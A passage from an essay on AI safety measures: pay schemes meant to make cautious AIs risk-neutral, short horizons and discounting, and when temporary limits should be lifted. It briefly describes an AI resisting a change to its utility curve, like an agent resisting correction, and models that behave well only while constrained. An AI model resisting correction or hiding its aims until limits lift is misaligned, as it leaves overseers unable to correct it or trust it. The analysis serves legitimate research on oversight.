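Forethought instead answers that the curve applies only to the AI's own resources. Hedge-fund traders are usually cautious with their own money, but their bonuses lead them to take more risks with the fund's. People could similarly pay a cautious AI in a way that makes it neutral about risks to a forest.

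For example, let s be the share of the forest that is still healthy when the contract ends, and pay the AI −100 × ln(1 − s) dollars. Saving half the forest earns $69, and saving 90% earns $230. Putting these payments into the curve gives a utility of s, so the AI is indifferent between saving 45% of the forest for sure and an even chance of saving 90% or nothing.

This works only for results with an upper limit, because the AI's utility can't exceed 1. No reward scheme could make the AI's concern for future people grow indefinitely in proportion to their number. This cap may be acceptable for a forest, and it also preserves the protection against Pascal's mugging.

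Deciding when to pay the AI is harder. For work that people can't evaluate yet, Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying later. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a payment worth $394 today has to be about $633 if it comes in five years. For a waste store that people will inspect in 300 years, the payment would have to be about a quadrillion dollars, several times the world's annual output. People would instead have to pay the AI sooner, based on their own predictions, so the AI would again be only as farsighted as they are.

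It is also unclear whether training can limit the curve to an AI's own resources. Dhoot and colleagues trained Gemma models to be cautious with their own resources, and the models also became more cautious about saving lives and about other people's money, though the effect was weaker. If an AI applied the same curve to lives, it would prefer a 51% chance of saving 394 people to a 50% chance of saving everyone.

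### Lifting the limits

Supporters of these measures can reply that the limits are temporary. People could keep AI systems short-sighted or cautious while they learn how to check what the systems value, and lengthen the systems' horizons once they have proved trustworthy. MONA has a setting for this, the number of future steps that count towards an action's score. Thornley's agents would let people shut them down and retrain them.

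But good behavior under a limit is weak evidence of good behavior without it. The agent that catches no fish for 49 years appears to be conserving them until its last year. A model that never hides an applicant's nationality may refrain only because its first step gets no reward from the second. Similarly, *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* points out that people often test a model on small sums of money before trusting it with large ones, although its attitude to risk may change with the stakes. Evidence of trustworthiness would have to come from elsewhere, such as inspecting a model's internal workings or lengthening the horizon in small steps where mistakes are reversible.

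Thornley and MacAskill think an AI with the exponential curve is unlikely to reason its way out of its caution, and they count this as an advantage. But such an AI also has a reason to resist being given a new curve, just as the agent with frozen discount weights resists a correction. People might be able to pay it to accept the change, and the payment would be small if the AI trusted them.

Temporary limits could also become permanent without anyone choosing that. No particular event marks when a system has earned enough trust, and the people who would benefit most from a longer horizon haven't been born. If a trained classifier has replaced the human overseers, it may keep applying its trainers' views long after they die.

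The expected loss from a limit depends mainly on this possibility. By Ord's estimates, delaying space settlement by a century loses only about one part in 50 million of the reachable galaxies. If there is a 1% chance that the limit becomes permanent and that settlement then never happens, the expected loss is 500,000 times the loss from the delay. Assuming that settlement never happens is pessimistic, because people could still settle space using short-sighted tools. But on that assumption, without discounting and if the long-term future is good, the limit has to reduce the risk of catastrophe by about one percentage point to be worth having. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the possibility that the limit is still in force in a thousand years would hardly matter, so a designer who discounts has little reason to plan for its removal.

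A law could set an expiry date for the limit, so that keeping it would require a new decision. But the limit would then end on that date even if nobody had yet found a way to check what the system values.
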